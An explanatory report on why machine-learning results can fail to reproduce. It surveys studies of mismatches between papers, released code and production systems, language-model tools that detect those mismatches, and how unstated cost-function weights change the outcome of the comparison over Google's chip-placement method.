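# Reproducing machine-learning results when the paper, the code and the production system differ

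## What has to match before a machine-learning result counts as reproducible?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Researchers mostly support their claims with experiments in which they build a system, run it on a test and publish the score. In the loosest sense, a result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again. The whole experiment takes place inside a computer, so in theory anyone could copy it, but readers seldom get all of it. They get a paper with a page limit, perhaps some code, and perhaps a product from the same organisation. These may differ from one another and from what the researchers ran.

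Concern about reproducibility predates modern machine learning. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces it to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. Around 1990, his doctoral students at Stanford had to leave their work in a state where a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. Buckheit and Donoho, who adopted his methods, wrote in 1995 that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". They considered the scholarship itself to be the software and the instructions that made the figures.

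### Basic terms

A model is a large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training. A cost function is a formula whose value an algorithm is designed to reduce, typically because a high value means the model is performing badly. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The negative of a cost function can serve as the reward. People also use "weights" for the multipliers that set how much each term of a cost function counts. The dispute over Google's chip-placement system is partly about unstated multipliers of this kind.

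A baseline is an existing method that authors compare a new one against. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect. The headline result is the number or claim that a paper or announcement is known for.

### Four versions of one system

The description in the paper is the version most people see. The experimental system is the exact code, data, settings and weights that produced the headline result. The released code is whatever the authors later make public. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) note in *Position* that some authors publish code for both training and testing, some publish only trained weights and the code to run them, and some publish nothing. The production system is the version an organisation uses in its own work or serves to customers.

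Any two of these can differ, and the damage depends on which two.

- When the paper and the experimental system differ, people who reimplement the method build something else, and the wrong component may get the credit for the score. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe image-segmentation results that rest on extra processing at test time which the authors barely mention.
- A conflict between the paper and the released code is a paper-code discrepancy, and so is a step present in only one of them. People who read the paper and people who run the code then study different methods. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, who sort such cases into differences, paper omissions and code omissions, give an example in which the described method rescales and shifts a signal freely. The code confines both numbers to between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink the signal and push it upward.
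- If the released code differs from the experimental system, rerunning it may miss the headline number even though the paper is accurate. An update after publication is enough, and Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, list such updates among the known causes of failure.
- A gap between the experimental system and the production system means that the published score no longer predicts what users get. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran one model with the same weights on 1,319 school mathematics questions. It scored 78.47% in the reference software and 61.87% in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.
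- Where the paper and the production system have drifted apart, customers credit the product with properties it lacks. Suppose a hospital buys a scan reader because of a paper on full-resolution images, and the product shrinks every image first to save time.
- Tests of the released code may reveal little about a production system that differs from it, good or bad. A company might repair a fault in its internal copy and leave the public copy alone. Outsiders who report the fault are then right about the code and wrong about the product.

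### What determines a result besides source code

More than the source code has to match. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) lists 41 design choices that can change an experiment's conclusion. The ones that most often matter when rerunning an experiment are the data, the split into training and test sets, the preprocessing, the weights, the settings, the random seeds, the library versions, the hardware and the evaluation script.

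Random seeds are the starting values for a program's random-number generator, which typically sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and others in which 16 identical training runs ended with test accuracies from 9% to 99%. That case is extreme, but fixing the seed does not fully solve the problem, because the same seed can give different results on different platforms. A library's code can also differ from its documentation. Keras, a widely used library, documented one method for setting initial weights but used a modified version in its code, and results then failed to carry over to another library, PyTorch.

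Hardware matters because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). Processors that split a long sum differently get slightly different totals. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and if two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. All the later text then follows from a different word. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

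One study tested each model under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many questions the machine handles at once), always choosing the most probable token to eliminate random sampling. For one reasoning model on AIME'24, a small set of competition problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations when the machine calculated in a 16-bit format, and zero in a 32-bit format. On the larger MATH500 test, the 16-bit deviation was only 1.04 points, so the size of the test matters a good deal.

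The evaluation script can affect a score more than all of this. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model's written answers to 1,319 mathematics questions using three different rules for picking out the final number. The same answers scored anywhere from 54.59% to 90.37%. Settings can matter as much. Raising the limit on answer length from 8 tokens to 1,024 increased strict accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the short limit cut off every answer. Nobody would publish a mathematics score with an 8-token limit, so comparisons between published and rerun scores are a better guide to the differences readers will meet. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports rescoring the model Dream-7B on a programming test and getting 44.5, where its developers had published 57.9. It attributes the gap to different choices in the evaluation scripts. Across 18 such comparisons, the median gap was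 about two points.

For models that work as agents, the surrounding prompts and tools must also match. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-engineering test with a standardised set of tools and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

Few papers record everything someone else would need to reproduce their results. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 conference papers for seven items: pseudocode, open code, open data, data splits, hardware, software dependencies and experimental setup. In 2024, 43% of the empirical papers documented at least five, and 1.7% documented all seven. Not every paper needs all seven, and documenting them all doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced, but readers have to guess at missing details.

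### Rerunning, reimplementing and replicating

Rerunning means executing the original code on the original data. This is usually called repeatability when the authors do it and computational reproducibility when others do. Rerunning exposes missing files and numbers that never came from the code, but it cannot expose a flaw in the method, because the rerun repeats it. Reimplementing means writing new code from the paper, which tests whether the paper describes the method well enough to rebuild it and whether the effect depends on some quirk of the original program. Testing the claim on new data checks whether the finding holds beyond the original sample.

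Researchers in different fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses. Barba found that most of the writers she surveyed who distinguish the terms follow Claerbout in using "reproduce" for rerunning and "replicate" for a new study with new data. A 2009 machine-learning workshop paper swapped the two meanings, and others copied it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, adopted swapped definitions for its badges in 2016 and reversed them four years later, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Coakley and colleagues do not distinguish the terms.

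Barba advises always defining the terms. From here on, this report uses the definitions in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. Reproducing a result means getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicating it means getting consistent results from new data. Running new code on the original data fits neither definition well, so this report still calls it reimplementation.

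The National Academies expect a rerun to show near bitwise agreement with the original result in many cases. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) attributes this expectation to computers being deterministic, but warns that modern AI software and hardware can introduce randomness. For other tests, Gundersen and colleagues offer a more useful scale. A result has outcome reproducibility if every individual prediction is the same, analysis reproducibility if the predictions differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and interpretation reproducibility if even a different analysis supports that conclusion.

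One example is a 1998 finding that one type of neural network reads handwritten digits better than another. If someone rebuilds both networks today, they will misread different individual digits than the originals did. If the same network still performs better by the same measure, the finding has analysis reproducibility, which seems the right standard for a claim about which method is better. For a claim about an exact score, the new score should also fall within the variation between runs, which can be checked only if the original paper reported that variation.

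It also helps to list what changed and what stayed fixed, because "we reproduced it" is vague without that information. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026) builds on a scheme with six components that can change: platform, research objective, implementation, method, actor (whoever does the work) and data.

### A small invented example

Suppose a team reports that its image classifier is 90% accurate on 1,000 test photographs. The paper describes the network and the training but omits a step called test-time augmentation. For each photograph, the team's code makes several altered copies (mirrored, cropped, slightly enlarged), runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. A second team builds the network as the paper describes, trains it with several seeds and gets close to 87% every time.

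For example, the model gives an untouched photograph of a cat 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", which is wrong. It gives "cat" 0.70 on a mirrored copy and 0.65 on a cropped one, so the average for "cat" is (0.45 + 0.70 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.60, which makes the averaged answer right. On other photographs, averaging turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it corrects 50 answers and spoils 20, the number of correct answers out of 1,000 rises from 870 to 900. Both teams did their arithmetic correctly, but they used the same name for two different procedures, one with averaging (90%) and one without (87%).

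Rerunning the first team's code reproduces the 90% accuracy, but reimplementing the method from the paper does not, because the paper omits the averaging over several copies of each photograph. Whether the omission matters depends largely on the baseline. If an older method scores 88% on single photographs, the first team's table shows the new method two points ahead, but it is one point behind when both are tested on single photographs. Customers may never get 90% accuracy either, since each extra copy requires another pass through the model and a production system might well drop the averaging.

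A gain of this size is realistic. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged over 30 versions of each image and raised one network's accuracy from 69.66% to 72.45% on ImageNet, a standard image test. But *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging over 50 altered copies lowered a small network's accuracy in classifying tissue images from 88.1% to 59.6%, and that averaging helped in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. So the second team cannot conclude from a three-point gap that hidden averaging caused it. To find out, it needs to run the first team's code with the averaging switched off (an ablation).

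### Mismatch and misconduct

Suppose the second team obtains the code and finds the averaging. It now knows that the paper and the code disagree, but the disagreement could have arisen in several different ways.

The authors may have honestly left the step out because they thought it too routine to mention or needed the space. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that this can also happen when one person writes the code and another the paper, or when the authors simplify the text for readability. In other cases the code changed after publication, so the mismatch reveals little about the system used in the experiments.

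Companies deliberately withhold code for legal or security reasons, or to slow down competitors, and they may be open about doing so. Hicsonmez and colleagues find the competitive argument weak, because withholding code gains the company only a little time if the paper contains enough to reimplement the method, and the paper has little scientific value if it does not. This is a fair criticism of how useful such papers are, but it does not imply that the companies are dishonest.

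Misreporting means claiming that the described method produced a number while knowing that it did not. Related practices include dropping difficult test items and picking the best checkpoint from several training runs without saying so.

The US rule on misconduct in research with Public Health Service support covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion, according to the Report on Research Compliance (2024). A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of one of those three offences, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Much machine-learning research falls outside this rule, but state of mind matters there too, and comparing a paper with its code gives no direct evidence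 of what anyone knew or intended.

Other records might show whether a discrepancy between the paper and the code was deliberate. A dated history of code changes can show whether a step existed when the authors ran the experiment, and logs and saved settings can show whether they switched it on. Correspondence can show whether anyone raised the problem before publication. An error that favours the headline result is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because researchers tend to look for mistakes when a score disappoints them and stop when it pleases them, so honest mistakes will often favour that result too.

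## How often do papers and their released code disagree?

No one has a reliable percentage for machine learning as a whole. The closest studies report figures ranging from 13% of papers to 78% of articles. They cover different fields, find cases in different ways and use different definitions of disagreement, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

### Cases that someone had already noticed

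Baumgärtner and Gurevych built SciCoQA, the dataset behind the signal-rescaling example in the previous section, to test whether language models can spot discrepancies between papers and their code. Only 92 of its 635 discrepancies are real, and a language model created the rest by altering working code.

To qualify, a conflict must be meaningful, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych take to mean that it changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. Examples show how their three classes, listed earlier, differ:

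- In a difference, the code contradicts the paper. One paper's cost function penalises negative values of a quantity and the code penalises positive ones, so training punishes exactly the values that the paper allows.
- In a paper omission, the paper leaves out an important part of the code, like the hidden averaging in the invented example.
- In a code omission, the repository lacks a step from the paper. One paper has each worker process make several updates per round, but the released loop stops after a single batch of data.

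Baumgärtner and Gurevych classify 55.4% of the real cases as differences, 31.5% as paper omissions and 13.0% as code omissions. Almost a quarter (23.9%) involve the loss function.

The real cases come from GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about software, and from attempts to reproduce papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories that each referred to a research paper. A small language model picked out 232 issues that seemed to describe a discrepancy, and manual checking cut these to 59. The researchers also collected 171 reports, each on an attempt to reproduce a single paper with public code. These came from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invites people to reproduce papers from leading conferences, and from two information-retrieval conferences. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies from the reports, and manual checking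 cut these to 65. Two language models then compared every remaining case with the paper and the code, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. This left 42 cases from GitHub and 50 from the reports, in 72 papers.

The mix of problems varied by source. On GitHub, 71.4% of the cases were differences, while half of those from the reproduction reports were paper omissions. This is probably because a user who files an issue can usually point to a sentence that the code contradicts, whereas someone rebuilding a method discovers what the paper left out. Some of the GitHub repositories are other people's reimplementations, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept because researchers may build on them. Conflicts in those repositories are not evidence about the original authors' code.

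For the synthetic cases, the researchers chose 204 repositories, half from computer science and half from other fields such as physics and statistics. GPT-5 read each paper with its code and wrote five changes that would make the two conflict, and the researchers sampled up to three. One change made a normalisation step divide a vector by the sum of its absolute values instead of its Euclidean length. The researchers later added 13 paper omissions, the class that models find hardest. The synthetic cases allow a larger test and cover fields where people rarely report discrepancies. They can't be used to estimate how common discrepancies are, because the researchers decided how many to make.

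SciCoQA excludes ordinary bugs, routine programming details, and mismatched hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training) if users can set them to the paper's values in a configuration file or on the command line. Suppose a paper gives one penalty in its cost function a weight of 0.5, and the released code uses 0.1 unless the user changes it. SciCoQA would not count this case, although anyone who runs the code with its defaults will minimise a different cost function from the one in the paper. The exclusion makes sense for deciding whether the code can do what the paper describes, but less sense for deciding whether people who download and run the code are testing the published method.

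### Reading one field's reward functions

Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), does count default settings. It covers 113 methods by which robot hands learn to grasp, turn and use objects. About half of the methods learn from a reward. Their papers typically list the reward function's terms and weights, and a released repository should contain a function that calculates the same reward. Abuelsamen, an independent researcher, compared the two for the 63 papers that had released code in a readable form.

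The comparison produced 39 entries. Eight are what the survey calls mismatches, where the paper gives one value or term and a named file contains another. The other 31 fall into weaker categories:

- Abuelsamen could not settle 14 of them, often because the converted text or the captured code was incomplete.
- In eight, the survey classes a component as absent from the released repository. Five of these entries plainly describe something missing, such as the training loop of a method called π*0.6. The rest describe extra code or different settings.
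- In five, the repository has moved on to a later version than the paper's.
- In four, the paper disagrees with itself.

So 13% of the papers with readable code had a mismatch. Counting all 39 entries would give 62%.

The clearest mismatch is in PhysHOI, which trains a simulated body to imitate recordings of people handling objects. On one dataset, the paper gives weights of 0.1 and 0.01 to errors in the object's rotation and rotation speed. The released reward function sets both errors to zero, so the weights have no effect and the object can turn the wrong way without changing the reward. Checking the success rate in a rerun would not reveal this, because the paper's criterion for success uses only position.

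PianoMime teaches robot hands to play the piano. Its paper lists two reward terms, with a weight of 2/3 for pressing the right keys and 1/3 for mimicking a human player. The released code sums about five unweighted terms, two of which always return zero, then adds a separate imitation term.

Abuelsamen wrote to the papers' authors on 19 September 2026 with the claim, the evidence and the sentences the survey would print, and gave them until 10 October to answer. PianoMime's first author replied four days late. He said the released code had produced the paper's results and that the paper's description of the reward "might be imprecise".

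An author of another method, DexPoint, disputed the claim that its code departed from its paper. One supposed departure was the paper's own formula with a cap added, another was a term with zero weight in the reported experiments, and the third came from a later revision of the code. Abuelsamen then removed DexPoint from the list of mismatches. One recipient forwarded the letter to colleagues without answering it, and nobody replied in substance about the other six methods, which the survey records as silence rather than agreement.

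Authors gave substantive answers to two claims, confirming one and overturning most of the other. Two answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason to treat the unanswered mismatches as provisional. Another reason is that Abuelsamen used a language model to help take notes on the papers and code, and several entries were narrowed or withdrawn after later reviews. Readers can check each mismatch because the survey links it to a file at a fixed revision.

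Applying SciCoQA's definition to the same 63 papers changes the count. Three of the eight main mismatches concern values in configuration files:

| Method | In the paper | In the released configuration |
|---|---|---|
| DeXtreme | A weight of −0.25 on changes in the robot's action | −0.2 in one file and −0.01 in another |
| Visual Dexterity | 32,000 simulated environments for training | 8,000 |
| PenSpin | Random forces that disturb the object | A force of zero |

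A user could presumably change all of these to match the paper, so SciCoQA would probably exclude them. DeXtreme and Visual Dexterity would still qualify on other grounds. For example, Visual Dexterity's paper includes a penalty on certain finger joints that is missing from the released reward code. The exclusions would lower the number of papers with a mismatch from eight to seven. But SciCoQA also counts missing steps as code omissions, and adding the five plainly missing components brings the total for the same papers and code to 12 of 63, or 19%.

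### Scanning hundreds or thousands of articles

Comparing papers with code by hand limits most studies to a few dozen papers. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to compare bioinformatics papers with their code. Its training and test set, BioCon, pairs sentences from papers about 48 software projects with functions in the code. In 1,130 of the pairs, three experts agreed that the function does what the sentence describes.

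BioCon also contains 5,650 "inconsistent" pairs, which the researchers made by pairing each sentence with five wrong functions, two from the same project and three from other projects. The five-to-one ratio therefore doesn't measure how often papers and code disagree. With that ratio, answering "inconsistent" every time would score 83.3%, so the best model's accuracy of 89.5% is less impressive than it looks.

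Xu and colleagues then ran the model on 44 recent projects from three journals. It compared each sentence about methods with the ten most relevant functions in the repository and flagged the sentence if none matched. On average, it flagged 22.4% of a project's sentences.

Human reviewers checked ten projects and agreed with the model on 78.6% of the sentences on average, with a range of 50% to 93% across projects. An error rate of 21% is a serious problem when the estimate is only 22%. If the model flags 22 sentences out of 100 and gets 21 of the 100 wrong, the real number of inconsistencies could be anywhere from 1, if all the mistakes are false alarms, to 43, if they are all misses.

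The reviewers found that the model both raised false alarms and missed real discrepancies. It flagged a sentence about a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong predictions) because the project calculated the matrix directly in a script and not in a separate function. It also accepted a sentence about training settings that the code did not contain. Xu and colleagues call 22.4% a conservative estimate, partly because projects with working links and papers in respected journals are probably better kept than most. That is a plausible effect of how they chose the projects, but it doesn't correct for the false alarms, which raise the estimate.

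Xu and colleagues attribute 55% of the confirmed inconsistent sentences to details that the papers' authors seem to have considered inessential, such as code for training or preparing data. Another 27% came from errors during development or release. One paper described a cost function with two terms, but its repository contained only one, and the authors explained that they had uploaded an earlier version by mistake. The remaining 18% involved factors such as internal servers and outside software. Some of these would hardly affect a user. For example, if a project gets a standard component from a well-known library, its own repository may contain no code for that component, and BioCon's method can treat the description as unmatched.

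Economics allows a much larger comparison, because several of its journals have long required authors to publish their data and code as a replication package. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the calculations in 4,452 packages from five leading journals. Their workflow flagged discrepancies with the findings published in the article or its appendices in 3,460 cases (78%).

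This tests whether the code produces the published numbers, not whether it matches the article's description, so it can miss a step that the article leaves out. The count is also of machine flags, not confirmed errors. Schwartz and colleagues say the work is ongoing and that less of the computing is finished for the appendices than for the articles.

Human checkers have reported much better results in related work. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and found that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible.

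The two results conflict less than they seem to, since one counts articles and the other counts claims. A single wrong number in an appendix might be enough to flag an article. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 150 numbers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to match. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^150, which is 78%, even though 99% of the numbers match on average. (These inputs are invented to show that a 78% flag rate could arise from rare errors. They are not estimates.)

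Code that reruns successfully can still contain errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier version of the 110-article study, reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor issues such as missing software packages. The high reproducibility rate came from the same set of studies.

### How much do automated checkers miss?

A count made by software also depends on how many discrepancies the software misses. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 41.3% of the real discrepancies and 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had written the synthetic ones itself.

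Paper omissions were the hardest discrepancies for models to find. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an omission it has to start from the code and pick out the details that matter from the many that no paper needs to mention. Models also did worse as the paper and code got longer.

The models may have relied partly on papers memorized in training. Without the paper in the input, they still found about half as many real cases. Repositories often contain a summary of the paper, which would help, but the models had probably also seen many of the papers before. Most did worst on papers from 2025, which their training data was least likely to include, so their detection rates on new papers may be lower than the averages.

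False alarms were less of a problem, at least for the stronger models. The researchers checked 224 reported discrepancies, in 20 papers, that matched no known case. They judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports to be correct, 85.7% of GPT-5's, and 68.0% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model. But even with a good model, the absence of a reported discrepancy was only weak evidence that the paper and code agreed.

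Later systems find more of the discrepancies. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on SciCoQA. Working alone, it detected 58.7% of the known discrepancies, and 91.5% of its reports were right (its precision). Dividing the work among several copies of the model, some starting from the paper and some from the code, raised detection to 75.0% but cut precision to 74.2%. They used a different model to judge the answers than Baumgärtner and Gurevych did, so GPT-5.4 may not account for all of the improvement from 46.7% to 58.7%.

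Liu and colleagues trace the extra false alarms to the different levels of detail in papers and code. An agent that reads a general sentence in a paper may assume one implementation and then object to code that uses another legitimate one. An agent that starts from the code tends to report trivial details. Which details are trivial depends on the paper. For example, storing numbers in a compact 8-bit format is essential to a paper about compressing models but hardly matters in one about a new classification network.

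The Dude system has its agents go back to the paper for more detail before they decide, and it filters out code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. It improved detection by up to 22.8% over the other methods tested. The precision figures exclude valid discrepancies that SciCoQA had not listed, so these count neither for nor against the system.

Detection rates go out of date quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well models find errors in policy-evaluation research. On test cases with a single error, the best detection rate rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. Finding the discrepancies in SciCoQA is a different task, so current models may not find 99% of them. But the 46.7% result applies only to the models tested and should not be quoted as the limit of what software can do.

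### Why these counts do not give a rate

The rate of discrepancies found in SciCoQA depends heavily on where researchers looked. Its 42 GitHub cases came from a search of 1,890 repositories, so at most 2% of the repositories contributed one. Its 50 other cases came from 171 reproduction reports, so the share there could be as high as 29%. This thirteenfold gap probably arises mainly because someone who sets out to reproduce a paper notices far more than a user who files an issue when something goes wrong. The small model that filtered the GitHub issues may also have discarded some real cases.

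Even these papers had more discrepancies than anyone had reported. For the 20 papers in their precision check, Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted the known discrepancies plus those the three models found and the researchers confirmed, leaving out minor ones. The total was 129, or more than six per paper, while the real cases in SciCoQA average 1.3 per paper. Papers entered the dataset because someone had already found a problem, so six is probably not typical of machine-learning papers. Still, the difference suggests that counts based on reported discrepancies are much too low.

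Studies also have to exclude papers they cannot check, so a field could lower its apparent rate of discrepancies by releasing less code. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 repositories produced by AI research agents but had to exclude 92 as unverifiable, 79 of them because a dataset or checkpoint was unavailable. They warn that their inconsistency rates describe only the remaining 96. Abuelsamen's 13% also leaves out papers with no readable code, and Xu and colleagues dropped five papers because of dead links.

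Xu and colleagues found that the average share of flagged sentences in 89 projects from the journal *Genome Biology* rose from 15.5% in 2022 to 22.8% in 2026. They suggest that people who shared code before journals widely required it were unusually confident in it, and that stricter rules have since brought in less polished projects. If so, the increase is partly a result of greater openness, and authors may be no more careless than before.

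Finally, the number of discrepancies is a poor guide to how much they affect results. Baumgärtner and Gurevych judged whether a conflict was meaningful by reading the paper and the code, and Abuelsamen reran none of the methods. A changed weight might move a score by ten points or not at all. The 110-article study in economics and political science is somewhat encouraging because its median reproduced effect was 99% of the published size, but it does not isolate the effect of coding errors, and its results may not apply to machine learning. To learn how often discrepancies change conclusions, researchers would have to find the discrepancies in a random sample of papers, fix them and rerun the experiments.

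## How can unstated cost-function weights change a result?

The weights in the published cost function for Google's chip-placement system differ from the defaults in its released code, and Google engineers recommended a third set in personal correspondence. Outsiders have since published enough measurements for readers to apply all three sets to the same layouts and see how the weights alone change the result.

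### How Google's method places macros

Engineers divide a computer chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement is the task of choosing where the macros go. Poor placement causes long wires, slow signals and high power use, or crowded spots where the wires don't fit. Human designers can spend months on this task, partly because commercial design software takes up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

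Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, applied reinforcement learning to the problem. Their headline result was that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human designers in power consumption, performance and area. It works as follows:

1. A program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, so that later steps have fewer objects to handle.
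2. It divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns.
3. A neural network (the agent) places the macros one at a time, largest first, each centred on a grid cell. The program rules out positions where macros would overlap or a cell would become too full.
4. Once all the macros are in place, a simulation positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
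5. The program calculates a proxy cost for the finished layout. The agent receives the negative of this cost as its reward, and it receives zero for every earlier move.
6. Training adjusts the network to make low-cost layouts more likely, and the agent starts again on an empty grid.

The agent needs tens of thousands of examples to learn, and running the commercial software for each one would take too long. Mirhoseini and colleagues call that software's output the "true reward", and they use the proxy cost instead because it is quick to calculate. They note that the proxy is useful only if it correlates positively with the true reward. After training, the commercial software adds the individual standard cells and measures the result.

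The system exists in several versions. The experimental system was Google's internal code. The production system, which helped design one of Google's AI chips, initially added simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. This shortened the wires by about 1% on average. Google released another version, Circuit Training, in January 2022. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), another Google team first replicated the *Nature* results with the original code, then rewrote the method, replicated the results again and released the rewrite. So the released code was never meant to be the experimental system. In 2024 Google renamed the method AlphaChip and released a checkpoint trained on 20 blocks from its own chips.

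### The formula and its terms

The proxy cost has three terms and two weights:

cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

Google supplies the program that calculates the cost terms as a binary, without source code, so the most detailed public definitions come from researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They worked out the program's behaviour with help from Google engineers and describe it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

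- **Wirelength** estimates how much wire the layout needs. For each group of components that share a wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle around their connection points and adds its width and height. It divides this by the width plus the height of the whole block, then averages over all the groups.
- **Density** measures how full the grid cells are. The term averages the densest 10% of cells.
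- **Congestion** compares the wiring that has to pass through each grid cell with the room available. Each cell has a horizontal and a vertical value, and the term averages the worst 5% of all these values.

The weights γ and λ set how much the terms of the cost function count relative to one another. Suppose a change to a layout lowers the wirelength term from 0.092 to 0.082 and raises the congestion term from 0.829 to 1.200. With λ = 0.5, the weighted congestion term rises by 0.186, which outweighs the 0.010 drop in wirelength, so training discourages the change. With λ = 0.01, it rises by less than 0.004, so training encourages the change. Two agents with identical code and data but different values of λ would therefore learn to treat this change in opposite ways.

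### Three sets of weights

Mirhoseini and colleagues state that they set both the density and congestion weights to 0.01. Circuit Training's defaults are 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. According to *Our Progress*, the TILOS project's dated public log, Google engineers told the San Diego researchers in August 2022 that Google's internal runs used a density weight of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.5 for both weights in their main experiments. Someone relying only on the *Nature* paper and the code would not have found this combination.

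Setting the weights in the released code to the paper's values may not recreate the original experiment. The engineers were describing internal runs in 2022, and the log does not record whether the weights had changed since the experiments in the paper. In an ablation in the *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues also varied the congestion weight for one block and judged 0.1 to be the "sweet spot", but they give 0.01 as the setting for their experiments.

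A later public benchmark still uses the published weights. Its documentation, Farama's *CircuitTraining Ariane v0*, sets both to 0.01 and cites the *Nature* paper, while Google's binary calculates the cost terms. Google may never have run the paper's weights with the released code's calculation.

### The same layouts under different weights

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in late 2025) tested the newer AlphaChip release. One test case was Google's public 133-macro version of Ariane, an open-source processor. The researchers fine-tuned AlphaChip from Google's checkpoint and compared its layout with one from a commercial placer made by the design-software company Cadence.

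| | Wirelength | Density | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.092 | 0.509 | 0.829 |
| Commercial placer | 0.075 | 0.743 | 0.999 |

The commercial placer's layout has shorter wires, and AlphaChip's is less crowded by both of the other measures. To decide which is better overall, we need the weights. With both at 0.5, AlphaChip's cost is 0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

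| Source of the weights | Density weight | Congestion weight | AlphaChip | Commercial placer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineers' advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.946 |
| Circuit Training's defaults | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.016 | 1.318 |
| *Nature* paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.092 |

AlphaChip clearly wins under the first two sets of weights and loses under the third, although neither layout changes. Wirelength makes up 12% of AlphaChip's cost when both weights are 0.5 and 87% when both are 0.01, so the *Nature* weights make the comparison mainly about wirelength.

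If the two weights are equal, AlphaChip has the lower cost when they are above about 0.042, and the commercial placer has the lower cost when they are below it. Raising only the congestion weight to 0.1, the value Mirhoseini and colleagues preferred in their ablation, again gives AlphaChip a slightly lower cost, 0.180 compared with 0.182. So the weights don't have to differ by a factor of 50 to change the winner.

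Cheng and colleagues could not run the full design process on this version of Ariane because Google's files lack the necessary timing and layout information. They did place the standard cells, and the commercial placer's layout then needed about 21% less wire than AlphaChip's. This agrees with the wirelength term, but it doesn't show whether the extra crowding would have caused problems later in the design process.

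### What if each layout had been made for its weights?

The comparison is limited because Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip with both weights at 0.5, so it accepted longer wires in exchange for less crowding. Scoring its layout with weights of 0.01 penalises it for a trade-off that its training rewarded. An AlphaChip trained with the *Nature* weights would presumably have produced a different layout. The commercial placer ran with its default settings and was not designed to minimise this formula under any weights.

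If density and congestion stayed the same, AlphaChip's wirelength term would have to fall by about 14%, from 0.092 to 0.079, for its total cost to match the commercial placer's under the *Nature* weights.

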